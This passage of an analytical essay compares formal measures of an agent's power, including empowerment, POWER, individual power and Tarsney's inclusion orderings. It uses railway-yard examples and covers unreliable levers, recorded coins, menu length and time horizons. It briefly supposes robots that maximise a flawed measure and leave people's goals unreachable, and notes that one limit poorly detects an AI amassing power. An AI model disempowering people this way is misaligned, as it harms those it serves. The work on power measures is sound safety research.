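Without chance, only details the agent can set, like the wagon's doors, cause problems for a neutral measure. The reliability requirement means that details nobody controls also cause problems once chance is involved. Reliability can mean either that the action can be inferred from its result or that the agent can be sure of attaining a chosen goal. These two readings can rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders, and each is hard to combine with one of the other requirements.

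### Levers that fail half the time

The readings already differ on the yard with two coin tosses. Empowerment ranks it equal to a sure choice between two tracks, while individual power with ζ = 2 and single tracks as goals ranks it lower. Kiefer, in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), writes empowerment as the variety of outcomes minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The coin tosses add 1 bit to each term, so the additions cancel and the two options tie.

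A second example shows how three measures differ. An operator chooses between tracks 1 and 2, but the mechanism fails half the time. In one yard, every failure sends the wagon to a siding, track 3. The other yard has no siding, and a failure sends the wagon to track 1 or 2 at random.

| Measure | Sure choice | Two coin tosses | Failure to a siding | Failure to a random track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
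| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0.19 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.42 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |

With the siding, an observer can identify the lever's setting half the time and learns nothing otherwise, which gives 0.5 bits. Without it, the wagon always ends on track 1 or 2, and the track matches the lever's setting three times in four, which gives only 0.19 bits. For POWER, a working lever yields the better of two rewards, worth 2/3 on average, and a failure yields 1/2 on average wherever the wagon goes. Both yards therefore score ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2. For individual power with ζ = 2, the yard with the siding offers three goals, each with a best chance of 1/2, and scores 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75. The other yard offers two goals, each with a best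 chance of 3/4, and scores 2 × (3/4)² = 1.125.

So empowerment is higher with the siding, individual power is higher without it, and POWER is the same either way. On the attainment reading, the operator fairly clearly has more power without the siding, because anyone who wants the wagon on track 1 or track 2 then has a 75 percent chance of getting it there, compared with 50 percent with the siding. Only someone who wants the wagon on the siding does better with it. Empowerment is higher with the siding because the siding makes failures visible to an outsider. This doesn't help the operator, since someone who remembers which lever they pulled can recognise a wagon on the wrong track anyway.

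Subtracting the uncertainty twice is not enough to repair empowerment for these yards. For ζ = 2, the lower bound that Heitzig and Potham prove for individual power is the variety minus twice the uncertainty. This quantity is −0.50 bits with the siding and −0.62 bits without it, so it still ranks the yards in the same order as empowerment.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* motivates the first reading by connecting it with the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that people avoid states where their actions seem to have random effects or none. The paper also describes channel capacity as the highest rate at which one can transmit information reliably, but this kind of reliability applies to long messages. An operator who worked the siding yard's levers a thousand times, with enough repetition built in, could send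 an observer a message of nearly 500 bits with very few errors, but no single wagon would be any more likely to arrive where the operator wanted it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a sharper example. A person has two goals and an interface that attains the intended one with probability 0.9 and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing. If someone swaps the controls and the person keeps using them as before, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never attains the intended goal. A perfect operator would notice the swap and use the other control, so individual power computed from the best available actions would not change either. The example therefore counts against the first reading only if the measure is supposed to include how people actually behave.

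Another of their examples does not depend on the person's habits. A robot can either help a person attain one of four goals or let the person flip seven switches that have no bearing on those goals. Over three steps, the switches give 9 bits of empowerment, because each step offers eight distinguishable choices, counting doing nothing. Helping gives 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore let the person flip the switches and leave all four goals out of reach.

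These cases are designed to show a conflict, but the measures also differ in situations drawn at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 one-step situations in groups of fifty, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and every outcome was a goal. They compared empowerment with a quantity that ranks these situations exactly as individual power with ζ = 1 does. The average rank correlation within a group was 0.58, so the two measures disagree on the order of roughly one pair of situations in five.

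### Recording an unrelated coin

Take the sure choice between tracks 1 and 2, and start recording how an unrelated fair coin lands. The left lever now leads to "track 1 and heads" or "track 1 and tails" with equal chances, and the right lever to the same two versions of track 2. Apart from the names of the outcomes, this is the yard with two coin tosses. A measure that is neutral between outcomes and unaffected by the coin must therefore give the sure choice and the two coin tosses equal power. The strong form of reliability, on the attainment reading, requires the sure choice to rank higher, so no measure can satisfy all three demands. (Unreachable tracks cannot rescue it, since adding outcomes that never occur is not supposed to matter either.)

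Some measures add up a contribution f(p) from each outcome, where p is the agent's best chance of bringing that outcome about. For these measures, we can work out exactly which functions f are consistent with the coin case. Individual power has this form when the goals are single outcomes and the agent is perfectly skilled.

1. Suppose the model records a coin only when the wagon is on track 1, and the coin lands heads with probability q. The contribution f(p) of track 1 gives way to f(qp) + f((1 − q)p).
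2. Invariance requires these to be equal for every p and q. In other words, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) whenever x + y is at most 1.
3. So f(1/2) is half of f(1), f(1/4) is a quarter of it, f(3/4) is three quarters, and so on for every fraction. Since f is increasing, it must be a straight line through zero.
4. Preferring reliable attainment requires f to curve upwards, which a straight line does not.

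The axiom that requires ζ to be above 1 therefore rules out the only form of f for which the coin makes no difference. With ζ = 2, an agent facing one sure outcome has an individual power of 0 bits. When the model includes the coin, the sum falls from 1 to ¼ + ¼, and individual power falls to −1 bit. On Heitzig and Potham's interpretation of negative values, this changes a situation where neither the person nor nature has any power into one where nature has all of it. Each further coin lowers individual power by another bit, or by ζ − 1 bits in general.

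If only the ranking matters, recording the coin in every situation does no harm, because it lowers every score by the same amount. But models rarely record details so evenly. Suppose one operator has a sure choice between tracks 1 and 2, which scores 1 bit, and another has a slipping lever between tracks 3 and 4 that works nine times in ten, which scores 0.70 bits. If the model records a coin only for wagons on tracks 1 and 2, the sure choice drops to 0 bits and ranks below the slipping lever.

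POWER has the same weakness if each new outcome gets its own independent reward. Recording one coin lowers the POWER of the sure choice from 0.667 to 0.617. With ten coins, each lever's value is an average of 1,024 independent rewards, and these averages are so close together that choosing between them gains the agent almost nothing. POWER then falls to about 0.505, barely above the 1/2 that an agent with no choice would have.

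The problem also arises without probabilities. Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, considers situations in which several people act and ranks them by how far one person can narrow down the result. A person with an action that has only one possible result ranks above a person whose most predictable action has two. If the model also records whether a bystander says heads or tails, the single result becomes two, and the person's rank falls.

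### What the straight line measures

Setting ζ to 1 makes f a straight line and removes the dependence on the coin. The resulting formula, log₂ of the sum of the best chances, is already used in computer security. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) measure how much an eavesdropper can learn about a secret from a signal that depends on it, such as the timing of keystrokes. They define leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the signal can multiply the eavesdropper's chance of guessing some fact related to the secret. They prove that this equals the logarithm of the sum, over possible signals, of the highest probability that any secret gives to that signal. If we replace secrets with levers and signals with tracks, this is individual power at ζ = 1 for a perfectly skilled operator.

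In the siding yard, someone who guesses the lever without looking at the track is right half the time. Someone who looks is right whenever the mechanism worked and in half of the other cases, which is 75 percent of the time. In the yard without a siding, guessing the lever that matches the track is also right 75 percent of the time. Looking multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 1.5 in both yards, so both score log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits.

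Issa and colleagues also prove that processing the signal without further use of the secret cannot increase the leakage. Adding a coin to the record and deleting it again are both processing of this kind, so the coin leaves the leakage unchanged. But the formula that satisfies invariance measures how well an observer can tell actions apart. At ζ = 1 its value is the same for the two coin tosses as for the sure choice, so it does not measure attainment, even though it is a sum of best chances.

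### Keeping the goals coarse

The proof depends on each goal being a single outcome. With coarse goals such as "the wagon is on track 1", the wagon's doors don't affect individual power, and neither does the coin, for any ζ. Heitzig and Potham made a similar proposal in 2025, which was to divide the possible final states into blocks and make each block a goal.

But the blocks then decide whether a random event counts as unreliability. If tracks 1 and 2 run to the depot, tracks 3 and 4 run to the harbour, and the chosen goals are "depot" and "harbour", the two coin tosses give a sure choice between two goals, worth 1 bit. With the four tracks as goals, the same levers give 0 bits. This is sensible, because a coin toss between two routes to the depot makes no difference to someone who cares only about reaching the depot. But the physical facts about the levers then don't determine how reliable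 an operator's control is until someone has specified which differences between outcomes matter.

A similar problem in the theory of choice under risk has a well-known solution. Some theories let people give extra weight to high or low probabilities. If they weight each prize's probability separately, dividing a prize into two equally good ones can change the value of a gamble. Rank-dependent utility theory avoids this by weighting the chance of getting a given prize or something better, which does not change when a prize is divided. Heitzig and Potham compare the exponent ζ to the weighting function in that theory, but their formula applies ζ to each goal separately. Using the same solution would require ranking the goals from best to worst, which a measure that is neutral between them cannot do.

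### Actions that change nothing

The conflict with monotonicity is milder, because if the agent makes no mistakes, it concerns only the strong form. Empowerment fails that form because a new lever can enlarge the feasible set without increasing empowerment. Suppose one lever gives tracks 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Adding a third lever with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 leaves empowerment at 0.67 bits.

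A general rule lies behind this. With the first two levers in equal use, the tracks come up with probabilities 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05. An added lever increases empowerment only if its own probabilities differ from this average by more than the current empowerment. The difference is the information, in bits, that an observer would gain on average from a pull of that lever:

difference = Σ p(o | new lever) log₂ [ p(o | new lever) / p(o) ]

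For the third lever this is only 0.03 bits, far below 0.67, so the best signalling strategy never uses it.

This freedom to ignore an action is also why empowerment satisfies the weak form of monotonicity. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* uses an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect to explain why one should look for the best mix of actions instead of assuming equal use. Suppose one action begins to do something different. With equal use, the outcome carries 0.08 bits of information about the action, because the different action is used 1% of the time. The best mix uses it half the time, so the outcome carries 1 bit. If a measure assumed equal use, adding more actions with the original effect would lower its value further.

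Adding the lever with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 does raise individual power slightly. With ζ = 2 and single tracks as goals, it goes from 0.698 to 0.705 bits, because the best chance of reaching track 3 has doubled. But individual power fails the strong form in other cases. Suppose a yard has the first three of these levers and the operator then gets the fourth.

| Lever | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
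|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| fourth (new) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The new lever helps someone who likes track 1 best, then track 3, then track 2. Of the old levers, only the first gave the wagon a 0.6 chance of reaching track 1, and when the wagon didn't go there, it usually went to track 2. With or without the new lever, the best chance of getting the wagon to any given track is 0.6, and to one of any two given tracks, 0.9. Individual power therefore stays the same whatever sets of tracks are on the list of goals. Empowerment stays at 0.29 bits, but POWER with uniform rewards rises from 0.610 to 0.615.

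POWER reflects the gain because a reward function can value track 3 more than track 2 while valuing track 1 most of all. Goals that the agent either achieves or doesn't leave no room for a second-best outcome. How serious this failure is depends on how much second-best outcomes matter, and they matter a good deal in a yard where levers often miss.

### Longer menus for people who make mistakes

Once the measure includes people's mistakes, even the weak form of monotonicity can fail. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses among k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person picks the intended option with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how accurate the person is. Every wrong option has a weight of 1 in the denominator, so each addition to the menu draws some probability away from the right choice. Individual power is then

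log₂ k + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ]

Let e^β = 11 and ζ = 2. With 10 options, the person picks the intended one with probability 11/20, and individual power is log₂(10 × 0.55²), or 1.60 bits. With 20 options, the probability falls to 11/30 and individual power to 1.43 bits. Individual power is highest when the number of options k is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 10 here. Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage because their robot would avoid overwhelming people with options, while a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

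Monotonicity fails here only because mistakes are combined with a preference for reliable attainment. With ζ = 1, the same person has 2.46 bits with 10 options and 2.87 bits with 20, and longer menus always score higher, because the gain when the person wants a new option outweighs the loss when they want an old one. With ζ = 2, the drop in reliability outweighs the additional goals.

The kind of mistake also matters. Elsewhere in the paper, Heitzig and Potham use a person who errs at a fixed rate and picks at random when they err. With a 10 percent error rate and ζ = 2, individual power rises from 3.05 bits with 10 options to 4.03 bits with 20. Whether longer menus reduce power therefore depends partly on how people's accuracy changes with the number of options, which is an empirical question.

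Bervoets objects that, in a setting where people choose well, it is hard to accept that adding options could count against someone who is free not to choose them. An error-prone chooser lacks this freedom. Adding 10 buttons to a panel makes a hurried operator more likely to press the wrong one, even if the operator has resolved not to use the new buttons. Bervoets also characterises a second ranking, which judges a situation by the person's least predictable action. An added option can lower a person's rank there, which would suit someone who might end up taking any of the available actions.

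One can also deny that the feasible set has grown. With 10 options, the person can give any one of the old outcomes a 55 percent chance. With 20 options, the highest chance they can give any outcome is 37 percent, so the new set of achievable distributions does not contain the old one, and monotonicity does not apply. This defence is consistent, but it makes the requirement harder to use, because deciding whether people have gained an option requires knowing how skilled they are.

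The lower score for 20 options seems correct as a prediction of what this person will attain. But that does not mean the person would be better off without the additional options, since rearranging the menu may help more than shortening it. Suppose the person first chooses among four categories and then among five options in the chosen category, and is as accurate at each step as with any menu of that length. The chance of getting the intended option is then 11/14 × 11/15, or about 0.58. If we ignore the delay, individual power is 2.73 bits, compared with 1.60 bits for the 10-option menu.

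The lower score becomes dangerous when a robot acts on a mistaken estimate of someone's skill. If the robot assumes e^β = 11 and the true value is 101, it will offer about 10 options when the best number is 100. The person then has 3.08 bits of individual power instead of 4.67, while the robot calculates that its menu is the best possible.

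## Rankings that change with the time horizon

The comparisons so far have mostly left out how long an agent needs to get what it wants. Once we include that time, the strong form of horizon robustness conflicts with neutrality and strict monotonicity, even when nothing depends on chance.

### Two near tracks or eight distant ones

In a railway yard called the near yard, the operator can send a wagon to either of two tracks, where it arrives after one step and stays. In another, the far yard, the wagon spends two steps on an approach line whatever the operator does, and in the third step the operator can send it to any of eight tracks. Suppose that power at a given horizon depends only on where the operator can get the wagon by then.

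1. After one step, the near operator can have the wagon in either of two places, and the far operator can have it in only one. By neutrality, one place is worth as much as any other. By strict monotonicity, two are worth more than one, so the near yard ranks higher.
2. After three steps, the choice is between two places in the near yard and eight in the far yard. By neutrality, any two of the eight are worth as much as the near yard's two. By strict monotonicity, all eight are worth more, so the far yard ranks higher.

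No single ranking of the yards fits both horizons. Weak monotonicity would allow a single ranking only if the yards tied at both horizons, which would mean that eight tracks were worth no more than two, and two tracks no more than one.

A measure that gives the far operator full credit for eight tracks after one step counts eventual outcomes, so it has an infinite horizon even if it is labelled one-step. This answers the possible objection that the operator has all eight tracks within reach from the start and only has to wait for them.

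The ranking under each existing measure reverses at some discount factor. For individual power, if only the final tracks are goals, each near track has a capability of γ and each far track has a capability of γ³. With ζ = 2, the sums inside the logarithm are 2γ² for the near tracks and 8γ⁶ for the far tracks. These are equal when γ⁴ = 1/4, or at a discount factor of about 0.71. For POWER, Turner shows that when rewards are independent and uniform, a state that leads through ℓ forced steps to a state with POWER p has a POWER of (1 − γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ p. The far yard has ℓ = 2 and p = 8/9.

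| Measure | Near yard | Far yard | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over n steps | 1 bit | 0 bits for n = 1 or 2, then 3 bits | n = 3 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 2/3 | 1/2 + (7/18)γ² | γ ≈ 0.65 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | log₂ 2γ | log₂ 8γ³ | γ = 0.50 |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | log₂ 2γ² | log₂ 8γ⁶ | γ ≈ 0.71 |

Either yard can lead by more than one bit, depending on γ. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the far yard scores 2.09 bits and the near yard 0.70. With γ = 0.5, the near yard scores −1 bit and the far yard −3. The γ at which the ranking reverses also depends on the list of goals. If every state on the way is also a goal, the far operator gets credit for putting the wagon on the approach line, and the reversal moves from γ = 0.71 to about 0.54.

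Turner published an example of such a change in ranking, in a small environment where the agent can go up, go down or stay. Going down leads to more POWER than going up when γ is near 0, and to less when γ is near 1.

### Delaying everything equally

Heitzig and Potham's delay axiom, by contrast, covers only the case where all capabilities are discounted by the same factor. Suppose both operators have to wait ten more steps before anything happens. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, each step of waiting lowers both operators' scores by 0.30 bits, so the scores fall to −2.34 and −0.95, and the far yard still leads by 1.39 bits.

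The reversal proof does not apply here, because it compares options that arrive two steps apart, and delaying both equally does not change that gap. Under constant discounting, a two-step gap multiplies the later option's value by γ², no matter when the gap begins.

This axiom is why each goal contributes its capability C, raised to a power, to the sum. Heitzig and Potham find that the axiom would also allow a logarithm of C or minus a negative power, but neither is defined at C = 0, the value for a goal that is out of reach. With the power form and the outer logarithm, a given delay subtracts a fixed amount from the measure. They use the same property in their robot's decision rule, where a delay lowers every action's score equally and so leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Such a robot would not give less weight to disempowering people just because the effect lay far ahead. A common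 delay also preserves POWER's ranking when rewards are independent and uniform, but it shrinks the gap. At γ = 0.9, the far yard leads by 0.15, and after ten more steps of delay it leads by 0.05.

Taken literally, the axiom never applies if every state must belong to some goal, a requirement called coverage. Under coverage, the state before the delay already satisfies some goal, so that goal has a capability of 1, and multiplying a capability by a factor below 1 cannot give 1. The derivation therefore needs either to drop coverage, for example by using only final outcomes as goals, or to treat the axiom as a rule about lists of numbers rather than actual situations.

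A delay multiplies all capabilities by the same factor only because of Heitzig and Potham's pragmatic choice of discounting. Their six conditions on a single goal would also allow a sure goal t steps away to have a capability of 1/(1 + 2t), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With ζ = 2, the sums are 0.22 for the near yard and 0.16 for the far yard. If both operators wait one more step, the sums become 0.080 and 0.099, which reverses the order. The axiom as written still holds, since it covers only common factors, but it no longer prevents a delay from reversing the ranking.

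### Power by when?

The reversal looks less like a defect when we consider what the operator needs the power for. An operator who must have a wagon in place after one step is better off in the near yard, while one who has three steps will usually prefer the far yard. The question "Which operator has more power?" does not specify a date, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for every date.

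This defence works best when the situation sets the deadline, as when a train will reach a broken bridge in four minutes and we want to know who can still stop it. Often there is no such deadline. Turner and colleagues complained that empowerment's horizon is arbitrary, and the robotics literature partly supports this. Salge and colleagues point out that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a 100-step horizon in a small maze, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, find that scores in a simulated grid are nearly as uniform at 32 steps. A useful horizon lies somewhere in between, at a length that depends on the size of the maze.

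Empowerment over a fixed number of steps also fails the weak form of horizon robustness. At n = 3, the far yard has 3 bits of empowerment and the near yard has 1. If both are delayed by a step, the far tracks lie beyond the horizon, so the far yard drops to 0 bits while the near yard keeps its 1. An agent that maximises three-step empowerment therefore picks the far yard when it chooses between the yards directly, but the near yard when a one-step track leads to each. This reversal is sensible if there is a real deadline, because the delay uses up some of the remaining time, but it is hard to justify if the horizon moves with the agent.

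### Weighting early and late options

A measure can combine all horizons instead of picking one. Schneider and colleagues add up empowerment over one step, two steps and so on, multiplying each further term by a factor λ of at most 1. They do this partly because the landscape is flat at long horizons, and they argue that the sum removes the need to find a horizon suited to each environment.

It removes n, but the ranking now depends on λ. If the sum runs on indefinitely, the near yard scores 1/(1 − λ) and the far yard 3λ²/(1 − λ), so the order reverses at λ ≈ 0.58. The ranking also depends on the length of the sum, which Schneider and colleagues set by the length of an episode. If the sum stops at three steps, the scores are 1 + λ + λ² and 3λ², and the near yard leads for every λ below 1.

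*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the weights a clearer meaning. Ji, Levine and colleagues measure how much an agent's choice of behaviour can reveal about the state when the process stops, which happens with probability 1 − γ at each step. In the near yard, the wagon has reached its track by then with probability γ and reveals 1 bit. In the far yard, it has arrived with probability γ³ and reveals 3 bits. The order reverses where γ = 3γ³, again at about 0.58.

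If the yard has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step, γ = 0.9 is an estimate that evidence could correct. Otherwise it is a time preference. Heitzig and Potham justify discounting by saying that goals can become irrelevant over time. That might also be an empirical matter, but they treat the discount factor as a normative parameter and note that a smaller one favours goals that people can attain soon.

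Their measure also combines time preference with attitude to risk. Capability does not distinguish a sure goal that takes longer from an uncertain goal that comes sooner, and the exponent ζ penalises both. Each step of delay is therefore discounted by a factor of γ^ζ, not γ. Raising ζ from 2 to 3 moves the reversal from γ = 0.71 to γ = 0.79, so a designer who only wanted to reward reliability would also penalise delay more. To control the two separately, the designer would have to adjust γ whenever ζ changes.

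Small errors in γ do limited damage. The near yard leads by 0.06 bits at γ = 0.70 and the far yard leads by 0.10 bits at γ = 0.72, so a small error reverses the ranking only when the two yards' scores are close. This does not help two people who disagree about whether γ should be 0.5 or 0.9.

### Perfect patience

As γ approaches 1, delays stop mattering. Turner and colleagues prove several of their results in this limit, where POWER depends only on where the agent can settle in the long run, including any cycles it can keep repeating. The far yard then has the higher POWER, 8/9 against 2/3. It also ranks higher under the repaired version of Heitzig and Potham's theorem, which ignores how long goals take to reach.

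The limit gives one ranking, but often an uninformative one. Turner proves that if an agent can get from every state to every other, all states have equal POWER at γ = 1. A person whose cell opens in fifty years then has as much power as a person outside, provided that both live forever and everything else is reversible. Turner also proves that at γ = 1 no action can be expected to raise the agent's POWER, and that staying put, where possible, preserves it as well as any other action. This is because whatever the agent could do after acquiring money or tools, it could already do by acquiring them first. Since a perfectly patient agent can lose power but cannot expect to gain it, the limit is a poor tool for recognising when an AI system is amassing power.

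It helps to rank situations just below γ = 1 instead of at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, but a small difference is enough to rank them.

This requires the order to stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. Turner states that it always does, but the proof has a gap. Turner infers that two POWER curves can cross only finitely often because POWER changes with γ at a limited rate. However, the function (1 − γ)² sin(1/(1 − γ)) also changes at a limited rate, and it switches sign infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The conclusion does hold in at least one class of cases. For deterministic environments where no goal's best policy depends on γ, Turner proves that POWER is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two different ratios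 of polynomials can be equal at only finitely many values of γ. Turner conjectures that POWER in general is made up of such pieces, which would probably close the gap if the number of pieces is finite.

Even where the ranking settles as γ approaches 1, no single value of γ is high enough to settle it in every environment. For example, if the approach line in the far yard takes 100 steps instead of two, the near yard has more POWER until γ reaches about 0.992.

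### Requiring every horizon to agree

The remaining option is to rank one situation above another only if it is ahead at every horizon, which leaves the near and far yards unranked. Some pairs can be ranked this way. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of everything worthwhile that another offers, on the same schedule, it has at least as much POWER at every γ when rewards are independent and identically distributed. A third yard with eight tracks one step away therefore ranks above the near yard. With uniform rewards, the third yard also has more POWER than the far yard at every γ below 1, but the theorem does not cover this comparison because the far yard's wagon passes through two states that have no counterpart in the third yard. The theorem's condition therefore misses some pairs in which one situation is clearly ahead at every horizon.

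"Every horizon" can also mean two things. Suppose one operator can get the wagon to a nearby track in one step, or to any of three other tracks in three steps. A second operator can get it to any of three tracks in two steps. The number of final tracks each operator can reach by each step is as follows:

| Deadline | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 1 | 0 |
| After two steps | 1 | 3 |
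| After three steps | 4 | 3 |

The ranking of the two operators depends on the deadline but not on the discount rate. With x = γ^ζ, the sum for individual power is x + 3x³ for the first operator and 3x² for the second. The first sum exceeds the second by x(1 − 3x + 3x²), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so the first operator has more individual power at every discount rate and for every ζ. With a deadline of two steps, however, the first operator has one track to choose from, while the second has three. Agreement across all discount rates is therefore easier to get than agreement across all deadlines, and a ranking that holds at every discount rate can still be wrong for someone who turns out to have a deadline.

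## The case for ranking only some pairs of situations

Most disputes about unreliable levers and time horizons concern pairs of situations in which each agent can do something the other cannot. One response is to leave such pairs unranked. On this view, one situation confers more power than another only if it is at least as good for every possible goal. The requirements support no further comparisons, so anyone who wants a complete ranking has to add to them.

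### Better for every goal

A utility function describes a goal by giving each outcome a number for how good it is. One feasible set includes another exactly when it allows a result at least as good under every utility function. If operator A can bring about every distribution that operator B can, A can copy whatever B would do, so A can do at least as well for any goal.

The converse can be shown geometrically. With three outcomes, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and a feasible set is a region without gaps or dents. If B can bring about a distribution outside A's region, a straight line separates that point from the region. Under some utility function, all points on this line have the same expected utility, and points on the side containing B's point have higher expected utility. B therefore does better than A for that utility function. With more outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional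 counterpart replaces the line.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes this ordering the first of two layers in a definition of power. It resembles David Blackwell's 1953 ordering of experiments, in which one experiment is more informative than another if every decision-maker does at least as well with it. Oberman compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one. Suppose the wealthy person can fund a clinic or read at home, and the mobile person can climb a mountain or read at home. Each position is better for some goal, so neither person has more power. They are not tied either, because letting the wealthy person also fund a school would break a tie but would leave these two unranked.

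The ordering satisfies strict monotonicity by definition, and it needs no weights on goals because it compares situations under every goal. It can also rank many situations in which control is unreliable. For example, the slipping lever ranks below the sure choice because an operator with the sure choice can imitate the slipping with a private random draw. If outcomes are whole courses of events, a larger feasible set is also at least as good at every horizon.

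Recording more detail can remove a ranking. If one operator's feasible set includes another's, but only the second operator controls the wagon's doors, the first set no longer includes the second once the model records doors. But more detail can never reverse a strict ranking. If the second operator's set included the first's in the finer description, it would still include it after we stopped recording doors, which contradicts the original ranking. Measures that count outcomes can reverse a ranking, because splitting one option into three can make it rank above a menu of two.

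However, the ordering does not rank the sure choice against the two coin tosses, because only the coin tosses can put a wagon on tracks 3 and 4. Heitzig and Potham want a measure to rank that pair. The ordering also does not rank a choice between tracks 1 and 2 against a choice between tracks 3 and 4, although neutrality requires them to tie.

A further problem with Oberman's version is that, taken literally, it never ranks two different states, because it describes a future by the share of discounted time that a process spends in each state, starting with the present one. Suppose a goal is worth 1 whenever the process is in state B and 0 otherwise. A person starting in A gets nothing until reaching B, and from then on does no better than someone who started there, so the value from A is at most γ times the value from B. A goal that rewards only state A gives the opposite result. Starting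 the count one step later fixes this, much as POWER leaves out the reward of the starting state. The problem has little effect on Oberman's own theorems, which mostly compare a person in the same state under more or less outside influence.

### Agents with unknown goals

Tarsney asks what orderings like this can predict about an agent whose goals nobody knows. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and ends at one of at least three outcomes. Each point in the tree has its own feasible set.

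The agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. The draw must be symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes does not change the probability of an assignment. It must also be regular, so that every region of possible assignments, however small, has a positive probability. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. Tarsney's results hold for every draw that meets these three conditions.

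| Definition | Situation A confers more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's feasible set includes B's and is larger | more often than B |
| Interiority | B's feasible set lies inside A's without touching its boundary | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A's feasible set includes B's and is larger, after some relabeling of B's outcomes | at least as often as B |
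| Permuted interiority | B's feasible set lies inside A's without touching its boundary, after some relabeling | more often than B |

Interiority gives the strongest prediction because the agent can take the best distribution in B, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and still have a distribution that A offers. The agent would even take risks to get to A. Suppose that in B it has four levers, each of which sends the wagon to its own track 70 percent of the time and to each other track 10 percent of the time, and that in A the figures are 97 and 1 percent. If the agent values only track 1, it would accept up to a 28 percent chance of ending up with nothing of value in order to move to A. If it values three tracks equally and the fourth not at all, it would accept up to a 9 percent chance.

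Adding neutrality through relabeling ranks more pairs of situations but weakens the prediction. In Tarsney's example, one branch leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other branch offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first branch's distribution into the first option on the other branch, so the branch with a choice has more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent takes that branch only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which has an even chance of being true.

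One objection is that such results are true almost by definition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow making a similar complaint about a related notion of power, and replies that inclusion also covers more specific things that agents are supposed to want. It covers survival if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same distribution as if it had been destroyed. It also covers information. Suppose there is a one-half probability that someone has crossed the wires of an operator's two levers. If the operator doesn't check, they get track 1 half the time whichever lever they pull. If they can check the wires first without giving anything up, they can choose either track for sure, or ignore what they saw and keep the even chances.

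Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit inclusion or interiority, since most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open.

### Two yards that symmetry cannot rank

A complete ranking would cover the remaining pairs, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees meets even the weakest of three standards of prediction. Under that standard, random agents must pick the higher-ranked option at least as often as the other under every permitted draw. With four outcomes, the two situations in the proof amount to yards with four tracks and one lever for each track. In the veto yard, pulling a lever keeps the wagon off that lever's track and sends it down one of the other three at random. In the boost yard, pulling a lever sends the wagon down that lever's track with probability 1/2 and down each of the others with probability 1/6.

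Let u₁ be the agent's utility for its favorite track, u₂ for the next, and so on down to u₄. The best lever in the veto yard has an expected utility of (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3, and the best lever in the boost yard has (3u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/6. The difference is

veto − boost = (u₂ + u₃ − u₁ − u₄) / 6

An agent who is easy to please, with three tracks worth 1 and one worth 0, does better in the veto yard by 1/6. An agent who is hard to please, with one track worth 1 and three worth 0, does better in the boost yard by 1/6. A symmetric draw may produce almost only agents of either kind, so whichever yard a ranking puts first, some permitted draw makes nearly all agents choose the other. A tie also fails, because it would require agents to choose each yard equally often under every draw.

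The numerical measures disagree about this pair too.

| Measure | Veto yard | Boost yard |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2, single tracks as goals | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| POWER, squares of uniform rewards | 0.422 | 0.444 |
| POWER, square roots of uniform rewards | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| Best chance of an event, averaged over all events | 0.646 | 0.646 |

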